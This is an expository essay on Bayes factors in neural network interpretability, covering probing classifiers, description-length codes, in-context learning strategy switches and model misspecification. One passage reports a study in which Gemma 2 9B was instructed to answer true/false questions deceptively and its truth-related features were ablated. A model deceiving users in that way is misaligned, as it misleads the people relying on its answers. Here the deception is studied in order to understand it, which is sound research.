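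## Can Bayes factors show what a representation encodes?

Comparing solutions in a network's weights means averaging over millions of weights. Probing addresses a narrower question with a much smaller model. Researchers record a trained network's activations for many words. Then, keeping the network's weights fixed, they train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of each word from its activations, such as whether it is a noun. These activations are a representation, and if the probe predicts the property well, researchers usually conclude that the representation encodes it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. Because a probe has relatively few weights, researchers can approximate its marginal likelihood.

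### Why probe accuracy is hard to interpret

High probe accuracy doesn't show that the network learned anything. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes on recurrent language models and on an untrained network with random weights. The probe on the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the probe on the best of the trained models at labelling parts of speech, and within 8 points on a more detailed grammatical task. The untrained network's activations preserved the identity of neighbouring words well, so the probe could apparently memorise word combinations and their labels. When trained on only 1% of the data, the probe on the untrained network did worse than giving each word its most common label.

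*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar problem with BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of the network.

Accuracy also depends on the probe. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. On the first layer of ELMo, another 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence about the representation.

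Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Always using the simplest probe doesn't solve the problem either, because *Pareto Probing* (2020) shows that researchers can game simplicity as easily as accuracy.

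### Scoring a representation by its marginal likelihood

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use the marginal likelihood to balance accuracy against complexity. Each of their hypotheses pairs a representation $R$ with a probe specification $P$, which fixes the probe's architecture and the prior on its weights. They score a pair as follows:

1. Run each text $x_n$ through the network and record the activations $h_n = R(x_n)$.
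2. For a given setting $\theta$ of the probe's weights, multiply the probabilities that the probe gives to the correct labels $y_n$. This is the likelihood.
3. Average the likelihood over the probe's weights, using a normal prior centred on zero. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, corresponds to a narrower prior.
4. Approximate this average with Laplace's method, using a simplified curvature matrix to keep the computation affordable.
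5. Choose the regularisation strengths that give the highest marginal likelihood.

The third step is the integral

$$p(y\mid x,R,P)=\int \Big[\prod_n p(y_n\mid h_n,\theta)\Big]\,\pi(\theta\mid P)\,d\theta$$

Immer and colleagues repeat this for each architecture and give the representation the highest score. They use the ratio of two marginal likelihoods, a Bayes factor, to test between hypotheses they treat as equally probable. A probe can still memorise labels from a noisy representation, but only with finely tuned weights, which have very little prior probability.

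The published scores are averages per example, so a small difference between two of them can correspond to a large Bayes factor.

### Results on 28 tasks

Immer and colleagues tested the method on 28 tasks. In some, the probe labeled single words for part of speech, tense, number or case, and in others it labeled the grammatical relation between two words. These word-level tasks covered English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese. Four English tasks concerned whole sentences, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The probes were linear or had one or two hidden layers of 100 units.

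Random representations never beat pretrained ones, and the best probe varied with the task and the representation. On the word and relation tasks, probes with a hidden layer usually worked best for pretrained representations, while a linear probe was best for two of the sentence tasks. Even linear probes could overfit. When the researchers regularised one too weakly on German parts of speech, the gap between its training and test losses grew and its marginal likelihood fell.

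fastText, which builds word vectors from fragments of words and ignores context, scored higher than BERT on tense and on every Turkish single-word task. Turkish marks grammar with chains of suffixes, so word fragments are especially informative. BERT scored higher on case in the other languages and on grammatical relations in all six. T5, a Google model released in 2019, scored highest on all four sentence tasks, but on two of them no representation scored much above random noise.

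Immer and colleagues' result for random representations is weaker than it sounds. Their random representation drew fresh noise for every example, so it didn't preserve which word it represented. The puzzling results in earlier work came from untrained networks, which preserve a lot of information about words. Immer and colleagues also tried a fixed random vector for each word, but didn't test an untrained network. Their experiment therefore shows that the method penalises memorising from noise, but not whether it can separate what a network learned from what was already in its input.

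### Choosing the best probe is not averaging over probes

The claim "BERT represents tense better than fastText" doesn't specify a probe, so a Bayes factor for it should average over probe specifications. Immer and colleagues average over the probe's weights but maximise over its architecture and regularisation:

$$\max_P\; p(y\mid x,R,P) \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \sum_P w_P\,p(y\mid x,R,P)$$

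where the weights $w_P$ add up to 1. For architectures, this makes little difference. With three equally weighted architectures, the average is at least a third of the maximum, so maximising overstates the log marginal likelihood by at most 1.1 nats.

The regularisation strengths matter more. If the prior lets a strength vary by a factor of a million and the data determine it to within about 20%, averaging over it instead of maximising would lower the log marginal likelihood by 3.3 nats. If each layer has one strength for its weights and another for its biases, a linear probe has two strengths and a probe with two hidden layers has six. Maximising would then favour the larger probe by about 13 nats. This would seldom change a ranking based on thousands of examples, but it could on small tasks where the probes have similar scores.

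The error can be much larger if every weight has its own regularisation strength, as in one of Immer and colleagues' additional analyses. Each weight's prior is then the zero-centred normal distribution that gives the highest score. If the weights are independent, a weight with no real effect still raises the maximised score by 0.12 nats on average, so 1,000 such weights would add about 120 nats. With a prior chosen in advance, they lower the score on average.

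### Marginal likelihood as code length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats the same trade-off as a compression problem. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until the receiver has the full set. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so a representation that makes the labels easy to learn gives a short code.

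The log marginal likelihood is likewise a total of one-step prediction scores:

$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n}\mid x,H)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1},x,H)$$

The code length equals minus the log marginal likelihood if the predictions are Bayesian, meaning that each one averages over the posterior distribution of the probe weights given all earlier labels. The difference between two such code lengths is then a log Bayes factor in bits, and multiplying by 0.69 converts it to nats.

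In an example with four nouns and four verbs, representation A puts the nouns in one group and the verbs in another. The probe has to learn each group's share of nouns, with all shares equally likely beforehand. The first noun gets a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and the fourth 4/5, which multiply to 1/5. The verbs also give 1/5, so the marginal likelihood is 1/25 and the code takes 4.6 bits.

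Representation B gives all eight words the same vector, so the probe can learn only one overall share. The labels then have probability 1/630, so encoding them takes 9.3 bits. This is more than the 8 bits needed without a probe, because the probe assigns some probability to shares that turn out to be wrong. The Bayes factor for A over B is 630/25, or about 25.

In practice, the probe is not fully Bayesian, and it stays fixed within each block. If the sender in this example transmits blocks of two, two and four labels, each split evenly between the two groups, the code for A grows from 4.6 to 4.8 bits. A probe that used the best-fitting share would predict a group's label with probability 1 after one noun from that group. It would need only 2 bits here, but a single exception would make the code infinitely long.

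A code from an ordinary trained probe is still a fair test of prediction, because the probe predicts each label before being trained on it, but the code is not an average over a stated prior. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the code's length depends on the learning algorithm and includes no explicit penalty for complexity. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the code's regret, a related quantity, gives an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights, so the code accounts for complexity indirectly.

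Voita and Titov compared this sequential code with a variational code, whose length is the variational lower bound with its sign reversed. The table shows some of their results for ELMo, with code lengths in thousands of bits. The untrained version keeps the trained word embeddings but has random layers above them.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Sequential code | Variational code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings: real / random labels | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
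| Parts of speech, layer 1: trained / untrained | 97.8% / 95.7% | 192 / 294 | 209 / 273 |
| Coreference, layer 2: trained / untrained | 92.2% / 90.4% | 55 / 65 | 56.8 / 54.3 |

In the first row, the probe is more accurate on the random labels, but its code for them is much longer. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, but the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten. The comparison of code lengths is not a Bayes factor, because the two codes describe different data.

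The second row does compare hypotheses on the same labels. If we read the sequential codes as marginal likelihoods, the evidence favours the trained network by 102,000 bits, or about 71,000 nats. We get that number by treating two million labelled words as independent, although many are repetitions of the same word. The untrained layer also needs far fewer bits than the embeddings alone, which need 462,000. Mixing in neighbouring words makes parts of speech easier to read, even when the mixing is random.

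The third row concerns coreference, deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The sequential code favours the trained network by about 10,000 bits, while the variational code favours the untrained one by 2,500. The codes use different priors, and the variational code can exceed the exact length by different amounts for the two networks. Voita and Titov conclude that the two methods agree, which is true of most of their results. But neither method is accurate enough to give a reliable Bayes factor when the representations are close.

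Researchers still use description-length probing. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies it to gender, and *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to the sound features of letters. Researchers seem to have used Immer and colleagues' method less on newer language models, so its main results still describe models from 2020 or earlier. A lack of software probably doesn't explain this, since libraries such as *laplax* (2025) compute the same kind of approximation.

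*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control tasks with two somewhat newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to check that its probes detect more than an activation's position in a chain of reasoning.

### A property can be encoded but unused

Suppose one researcher thinks a network encodes tense and uses it, and another thinks it encodes tense but never uses it. Given the activations, both hypotheses assign the same probability to the tense labels, so probing data give a Bayes factor of exactly 1 between them. This holds even if the marginal likelihood strongly favours the network's representation over random noise. The calculation uses the activations and the labels people gave to the text, but not the network's output, so deleting every layer after the probed one would leave the result unchanged.

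Networks encode some properties that don't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. A probe recovered tense from the simplest network with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this information came from pretrained word embeddings. In a related experiment, starting from random embeddings reduced the probe's accuracy from 84% to 60% (guessing would give 50%).

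To test directly whether BERT uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed that property from the model's final layer. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict the property much better than always guessing the most common label. Removing broad parts of speech reduced the accuracy of BERT's word predictions from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. But removing information about where phrases begin raised the accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%, even though a probe could identify phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy.

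Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the phrase example shows that a property can be readable by a probe and still be unimportant at that point in the network. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

Newer models show the same gap. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, a full probe reached its maximum accuracy at every layer, while the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the count, although probes could decode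 little about the count from those activations. Low marginal likelihood is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use an activation.

### Turning a probe into a test of a mechanism

Testing whether the network uses the information a probe finds requires data on the network's outputs under interventions. The probe is then useful for choosing where to intervene. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, likewise recommends using probes to compare and rank candidate locations, and warns that probing doesn't establish causation.

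Suppose a probe finds a direction in the activations that separates singular from plural subjects. Under the "used" hypothesis, shifting an activation along this direction changes the verb form more often than a random shift of the same size. Under the "unused" hypothesis, both shifts change it at the same rate. In an experiment with 100 new prompts for each kind of shift, the verb changes on 30 prompts for the probe's direction and on 10 for random directions. With a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on the single rate under "unused", and a uniform prior under "used" on all pairs of rates in which the rate for the probe's direction is higher, the Bayes factor is about 160 to 1 in favor of "used".

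Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, collected data of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model that they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked the features both by alignment with a truth probe and by how strongly the model's answer responds to small changes in each one. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13.0% of answers, compared with 6.1% for 16 features that ranked high only on probe alignment and 1.0% for random features.

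The probe's weights were therefore a poor guide to what the model used, though better than chance. The comparison partly favours the shared features, because the second ranking already measures their influence on the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues chose larger sets of features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was narrower, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

The direction of the changes is also informative. In a run with 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way. One hypothesis is that these features provide evidence for "true", so an unknown share of the changes, between 0.5 and 1, should be towards "false". The log Bayes factor is about 44 nats in favour of this hypothesis over one in which changes are equally likely in both directions. But any damage to the model might push its answers towards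 "false", which would produce the same pattern. Random removals could test this, but if they change 1% of answers, 800 statements would yield only about eight changes, so the researchers would need many more statements or larger random removals.

A test that only removes information can also miss a property that the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting one component to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input. Setting it to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. A test of whether the network uses a property should therefore change the property's value as well as remove it, and each hypothesis should predict the results of both interventions.

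## Can Bayes factors explain which strategy a transformer learns?

A transformer trained on a limited set of tasks often learns a general method first and memorises the tasks later, as in the regression experiments of Carroll and colleagues. They explained this with the free energy formula but didn't calculate a Bayes factor. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, wrote out a Bayes factor comparing the two strategies and used it to predict a transformer's outputs throughout training.

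### Two ways to predict from context

In-context learning means that a model adapts its predictions to the examples in its input while its weights stay the same. Wurgaft and colleagues studied it in three settings. In each, they drew $D$ tasks from a broad distribution and built all the training sequences from those tasks.

- In the urn setting, each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types. The transformer sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next.
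- In linear regression, the tasks are like those in Carroll and colleagues' experiments.
- In classification, each task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. The transformer sees noisy copies of several labelled items, then has to label a new noisy copy of one of them.

Each setting has a memorising predictor, which considers only the $D$ training tasks, and a generalising predictor, which allows for any task from the broad distribution. In linear regression, the generalising predictor is ridge regression.

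Suppose there are only two training urns of red and blue balls, one 90% red and the other 50% red. A sequence from a new urn has one red ball and nine blue. The memorising predictor puts almost all its weight on the 50% urn, because the other would hardly ever produce nine blue balls in ten draws, and gives the next ball a 50% chance of being red. The generalising predictor adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the counts and gives a chance of 2/12, or 17%. But the memorising predictor does better on sequences from the two training urns, because it can identify the urn from only a few draws.

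Wurgaft and colleagues compared the transformers' outputs with both predictors and found the same pattern as Carroll and colleagues in all three settings. The transformers memorised with few tasks, generalised with many, and switched from one to the other in between.

### The posterior odds of memorising

The proposed explanation treats the transformer as a Bayesian learner that is unsure which predictor to use. Its output is a weighted average of the two predictions, and the weight on memorising is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, where $\eta$ is the log posterior odds of memorising against generalising. After $N$ training steps,

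$$\eta(N,D) = \underbrace{\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)}_{\text{log Bayes factor}} \;-\; \underbrace{\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big)}_{\text{minus the log prior odds}}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the loss gap, which is the generalising predictor's average loss on training sequences minus the memorising predictor's. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the estimated complexities, in bits, of the memorising and generalising predictors, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are free parameters.

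The derivation starts from each predictor's marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over all the weight settings that implement the predictor. Those settings all make the same predictions, so they have the same likelihood, and the average equals that likelihood. Each predictor is therefore a simple hypothesis, and the Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio. For a learner that made full use of $N$ training sequences, the log Bayes factor would be $N\,\Delta L$. Networks learn more slowly than that, and their loss tends to fall as a power of training time, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace $N$ with a smaller effective number, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

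The remaining part of the average is the prior probability that a network implements the predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues assume a simplicity prior proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$. They estimated $K$ by bundling the Python code for each predictor with any data it needs, compressing the bundle with four standard programs and taking the size of the smallest file. This size grows with $D$ for the memorising predictor, which needs a table of all $D$ tasks, but not for the generalising predictor.

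The prior's penalty on memorising depends heavily on the exponent $\beta$. A table of 4,096 urns with eight ball types, at 32 bits per number, takes about a million bits. If we ignore the generalising predictor's much smaller file, the penalty is about 727,000 nats with $\beta = 1$ and 710 nats with $\beta = 0.5$.

The whole complexity penalty is in the prior odds here, since neither predictor has free parameters to fit to the training data. The penalty also stays the same as training continues, whereas in Carroll and colleagues' version it grows with the logarithm of the sample size, because weights that only approximate a solution are ruled out as the data accumulate.

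The derivation has a gap. The published definition of the effective number divides by the predictor's own loss. If each predictor had its own effective number, multiplying by the loss would cancel that division, so both predictors would have the same log-likelihood and the Bayes factor would always be 1. The final formula avoids this by using one effective number for both. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the first term an assumption about how quickly networks respond to evidence, not a consequence of Bayes's theorem.

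### When should the switch happen?

The transformer should switch from generalising to memorising when the two terms are equal. Writing $\Delta K$ for the whole complexity term, this happens at

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose the complexity gap $\Delta K$ is 50 nats, the rate $\gamma\,\Delta L$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The switch comes after $(50/0.5)^2$, or 10,000 steps. Doubling the complexity gap or halving the rate moves it to 40,000 steps. Adding tasks increases the gap, because the table gets longer, and lowers the rate, because the generalising predictor's disadvantage shrinks. The switching time can therefore grow faster than the number of tasks.

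The switching time doesn't determine how strong the evidence is. If the complexity gap and the rate are both ten times smaller, the switch still comes at 10,000 steps, but it is much more gradual:

| Training steps | Weight on memorising, gap 50 and rate 0.5 | Weight on memorising, gap 5 and rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | under 0.001% | 19% |
| 9,000 | 7% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 11,000 | 92% | 56% |
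| 20,000 | nearly 100% | 89% |

At the switch, the log Bayes factor is 50 nats in one case and 5 in the other. A researcher who fits the formula to a transformer's outputs infers the size of the Bayes factor largely from how abruptly those outputs change.

### How well does the formula fit?

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 maps. Each map covers 11 training runs, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks, at many points during training. They fitted the formula's three parameters once per map on 80% of the conditions and tested it on the other 20%. An earlier method, which fits a separate weight for every condition, would have needed over 900 parameters for many of these maps.

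| Setting | Match with the transformer's predictions | Correlation between the formula's weight and the transformer's relative closeness to memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Mean rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | Mean $R^2$ 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Mean agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

The last column is more informative. The comparison uses sequences from the training tasks. With thousands of tasks, the two predictors give nearly the same answers on those sequences, so almost any weighting of the two would match the transformer well.

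Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without $\beta$, the prior penalised complexity far too heavily, and without $\alpha$, the formula predicted memorisation much too early. The fitted $\beta$ fell as the researchers widened the transformer's feedforward layers, which is consistent with wider transformers memorising more.

The switching formula was fairly accurate in the urn setting. Wurgaft and colleagues trained for up to 10 million steps to observe the switch with 512 tasks. The switching time did grow faster than the number of tasks, but the last two switches came later than predicted. These runs also used a gradually falling learning rate. With a constant rate, the outputs often stopped moving towards the memorising predictor before they reached it, although the formula predicts that they should reach it. A falling rate solved this problem in regression with 500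 warm-up steps but not with 5,000.

Two other exceptions are more awkward. At the start of training, the prior dominates and the formula wrongly predicts that an untrained network generalises perfectly, so Wurgaft and colleagues excluded that period. In three classification conditions, the compressed files for the two predictors were about the same size, although the transformers clearly tended to memorise when there were few tasks. The researchers multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five in those conditions, which improved the fit. They call it a crucial limitation that the formula links file size so simply to difficulty for a transformer.

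### Whose Bayes factor is it?

The Bayes factor here compares two learned solutions, as an idealised learner would when choosing between two predictors. It does not measure the evidence for Wurgaft and colleagues' account of training. A Bayes factor for that account would take the transformer's outputs as data and compare rival accounts of how it learns, each with an error model and a prior on its free parameters. Unlike that Bayes factor, a high $R^2$ at the best-fitting values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ includes no penalty for fitting them.

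The factor isn't an independent measure of the training data either. In the example above, suppose that each step uses 64 sequences and the loss gap is 0.01 nats per sequence. After 10,000 steps, an ideal learner would have 6,400 nats of evidence for memorising, but the fitted formula gives 50. The difference comes from $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, which describe how the network responds to the evidence and which the researchers fitted to its outputs.

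*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) instead derives the learning curve of a Bayesian learner in a model that generates documents from a fixed set of topics. If the topics have $P$ parameters in total and there are $n$ training tokens, the learner's excess loss is about $P/(2n)$, which is the rate at which the BIC penalty, $\frac{P}{2}\ln n$, grows with each token. The theory also gives a threshold number of topics above which the general solution appears first and later gives way to a specialised one. The rate is derived from the model rather than fitted to data, so measurements could contradict it, and real transformers may learn at a different rate.

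Wurgaft and colleagues reply to doubts about their abstraction by pointing out that it predicts a transformer's outputs almost perfectly without using its weights. This supports the part of their account that says the loss gap and something like complexity strongly influenced what the transformers did, because three parameters could not otherwise have matched so many conditions. It is much weaker evidence that training weighs two separate strategies against each other, because a learner that never does so can produce the same sequence of behaviour.

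*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studied such a learner on the regression task. Its kernel machines combine a fixed set of features and cannot form new circuits. As the training set grows, a kernel machine fits the memorising solution piece by piece, starting with low-degree polynomials. The pieces up to degree three happen to be close to the generalising solution. On this account, the machine learns only the memorising solution, and it generalises for a while because it has so far fitted only the low-degree pieces.

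Turnbull and Simon then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers. They always used 256 training tasks with the same mean and spread, but varied the kurtosis, which depends on how heavy a distribution's tails are. Transformers trained on ordinary random tasks were the earliest to start memorising. Cutting the kurtosis to 30% delayed memorising, and when they removed it entirely, the transformer was still generalising at the end of the run.

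This result is a problem for the compression-based prior. The formula depends on the tasks only through the loss gap and the file sizes, and a table of 256 tasks takes up about the same space whatever its kurtosis. The formula therefore predicts similar switching times unless the loss gap differed a lot between the sets. Fitting the formula to these runs would test it directly. Turnbull and Simon's theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, so it can't yet replace the Bayesian account in the other two settings.

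### Four algorithms and a race between circuits

Two predictors are also too few for some tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before, and found four algorithms. A transformer could memorise or generalise, and could do either using how often each state occurs or how often each state follows another. Wurgaft and colleagues expected their formula to be straightforward to extend to such tasks, but they didn't extend it.

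Gibson and colleagues also traced a circuit for each algorithm by ablating one connection at a time. The better of the two generalising algorithms uses an induction head, which copies what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The better of the two memorising algorithms compresses the whole sequence into a vector that identifies the chain, then looks up that chain's stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from another chain, the transformer's predictions followed the other chain.

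With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformers went straight to memorising. Above that number they formed an induction head first. Gibson and colleagues explain this boundary as a race, in which the circuit that predicts better early on gets more influence over the output and so more of the training signal. Three results support them:

- At 94 chains, 64 runs that differed only in their random seeds split into two groups. Some formed the induction head early, and others hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps.
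- Slowing the learning of the induction head, with the architecture and data unchanged, roughly doubled the number of chains at the boundary.
- Speeding up memorisation, by telling the network which chain each sequence came from, raised the boundary tenfold.

The loss gap and the compressed files are the same for every seed, so a formula built from them gives every seed the same answer. It could still describe the average run. The second result is harder to explain with such a formula, because slowing one circuit changes neither the evidence nor the length of any description. The fitted parameters would have to change instead, and in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments they may already be compensating for differences in learning speed.

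Gibson and colleagues estimate a second boundary at about 7,000 chains, beyond which they expect the network never to memorise because it lacks the capacity. The Bayesian formula predicts no such boundary, because it gives a finite, though possibly enormous, switching time whenever there is any loss gap. The estimate of 7,000 is extrapolated from shorter runs, so experiments haven't yet distinguished between the two predictions.

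The memorising circuit could also generalise. Given enough chains and a large enough vector, a simplified version matched the best generalising predictor without using an induction head. Two transformers could therefore produce the same generalising outputs through different mechanisms.

### Transformers that compare hypotheses in their input

Other studies examine whether a trained transformer performs Bayesian model selection on its input. In these studies, the data are the examples in one prompt, and the hypotheses are about the rule that produced them. A transformer could do this well even if its training was nothing like Bayesian updating, and it could do this poorly even if its training resembled Bayesian updating.

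*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) uses problems in which the correct Bayes factor is known exactly. In one, the prompt shows pairs of symbols from a set of 16, related by either a rotation, which shifts every symbol by the same amount, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The first pair has probability 1/16 under both rules. If the rule is a rotation, the first pair determines the rest, so they have probability 1, while under an arbitrary mapping the second pair has probability 1/15 and the third 1/14. After three pairs that fit a rotation, the Bayes factor in favor of a rotation is therefore 15 × 14 = 210.

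A small transformer trained on this problem gave probabilities for "rotation" that were off by 0.04 on average. When the researchers relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence, the error rose to 0.92. Relabelling did not hurt accuracy when the special rule swapped symbols in pairs, and the error there was 0.003. This is presumably because the transformer can recognise a swap by matching symbols, without doing arithmetic. The transformer failed on rules of the form $ax+b$ even without relabelling, and a model nine times larger did no better. Five general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025 had errors between 0.18 and 0.50 on the swapping problem, although Dalal and colleagues could measure these models' probabilities only roughly.

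Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on a mixture of simple Markov chains, where the next symbol depends on the last one, and complex chains, where it depends on the last three. A complex chain can imitate any simple one, but the transformers still used the simple statistics when given a sequence from a simple chain. Comparing marginal likelihoods would favor the same choice. With three possible symbols and a sequence of 300, the BIC penalty is 137 nats larger for the complex hypothesis, while its extra flexibility improves the best fit by only about 24 nats on average. Transformers trained only on complex chains applied the complex statistics to simple sequences too. An ideal Bayesian learner would do the same, because its prior would not include simple chains as a separate hypothesis.

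## What does a large Bayes factor mean when every listed hypothesis is wrong?

A Bayes factor compares only the hypotheses that researchers list, so it cannot favour one they left out. Similarly, a learner whose prior leaves out simple Markov chains cannot favour them, even when the sequence comes from one. A factor of a million for circuit A over circuit B means that A predicted the measurements far better than B did. Both may still have predicted them badly, and an unlisted circuit may have done better than either.

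*Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* tested what happens when the true hypothesis is missing. The researchers took a noise-free wiring diagram generated by one model of how neurons connect, removed that model from the list and compared the rest. The probability concentrated on one or two of the remaining models, usually those most similar to the missing one, and the models that ended with zero probability were almost all among the least similar. The ranking was therefore informative about which models resembled the true one, but the top model's high probability was misleading because that model was still wrong.

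### The least wrong hypothesis wins

The KL divergence, which measured how far a circuit's word probabilities are from the full network's, also measures how wrong a hypothesis is. If $g$ is the distribution that really produces the data and $f_i$ is the distribution under hypothesis $H_i$, the divergence is

$$D_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}\!\left[\ln\frac{g(x)}{f_i(x)}\right]$$

This is the average log probability per observation, in nats, lost by predicting with the hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. It is zero only if the two distributions match. For a composite hypothesis, $f_i$ is computed at the setting of the open details that brings the hypothesis closest to the true distribution. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) calls this setting the pseudo-true parameter, and the posterior normally concentrates around it as data accumulate.

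With $n$ independent observations, the log Bayes factor is approximately

$$\ln B_{12} \approx n\,(D_2 - D_1)$$

plus terms that grow more slowly. Suppose circuit A loses 0.010 nats per prompt and circuit B loses 0.011. For most purposes they are equally good. After 100,000 independent prompts, the expected log Bayes factor is 100 nats, or odds of about $10^{43}$ to 1 for A. A hypothesis with the true probabilities would beat A by 1,000 nats. As with words sampled from the full network, more prompts bring near-certainty about almost any pair of wrong circuits.

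The log Bayes factor also varies a lot around its expected value from one experiment to another. When divergences are this small, the log probability ratio between the truth and a hypothesis has a per-observation variance of about twice the divergence. If the two circuits make unrelated errors, the standard deviation of their log Bayes factor is therefore about $0.2\sqrt n$ nats.

| Independent prompts | Expected log Bayes factor | Over 100 to 1 for the better circuit | Over 100 to 1 for the worse circuit |
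|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 nat | 29% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 10 nats | 60% | 24% |
| 100,000 | 100 nats | 93% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 nats | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

With 10,000 prompts, 84% of experiments give odds above 100 to 1, and in more than a quarter of those the worse circuit wins.

### Overconfidence in evolutionary trees and brain scans

Biologists have met this problem when using Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA. The methods often assign probabilities near 100% to trees that contradict each other. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, traced much of this to comparing wrong models.

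In their simplest example, a fair coin is tossed, and the two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Both are equally wrong, but after a long run of tosses their probabilities are usually far from 50%, because every head in excess of an even split adds to the evidence for 0.6, every extra tail does the same for 0.4, and the excess is rarely small. The probability of each hypothesis falls between 1% and 99% in only 27% of datasets with 1,000 tosses, and in 0.9% of those with a million. A run with 520 heads in 1,000 gives odds of 11 million to 1 for 0.6, although a fair coin produces at least that many heads about one time in nine.

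Yang and Zhu then changed the first hypothesis from 0.4 to 0.42, which makes it less wrong than the other. With 1,000 tosses, 14.8% of datasets still give the worse hypothesis a probability above 99%. The problem disappears when both hypotheses are wrong in the same direction, as with 0.4 and 0.42.

They found the same pattern in simulated DNA from four species. Mutation rates varied along the sequence, but the analysis assumed a constant rate. A wrong evolutionary tree got a probability above 99% in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 positions, 16.6% with 10,000, 9.7% with 100,000 and none with a million. More data can therefore make confident errors more frequent before making them rarer.

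This can happen even when the hypotheses aren't wrong. For example, a researcher might compare "removing the head raises the score" with "removing the head lowers the score" when removal has no average effect. Both hypotheses include effects arbitrarily close to zero. Yang and Zhu show that the posterior probability of either hypothesis is then equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, however large the sample. If the researcher also assumes a standard deviation three times too small, one of the hypotheses gets a probability above 99% in about 44% of experiments, instead of 2%. Treating 50 prompts from each template as independent has the same effect if scores from the same template have a correlation of about 0.16.

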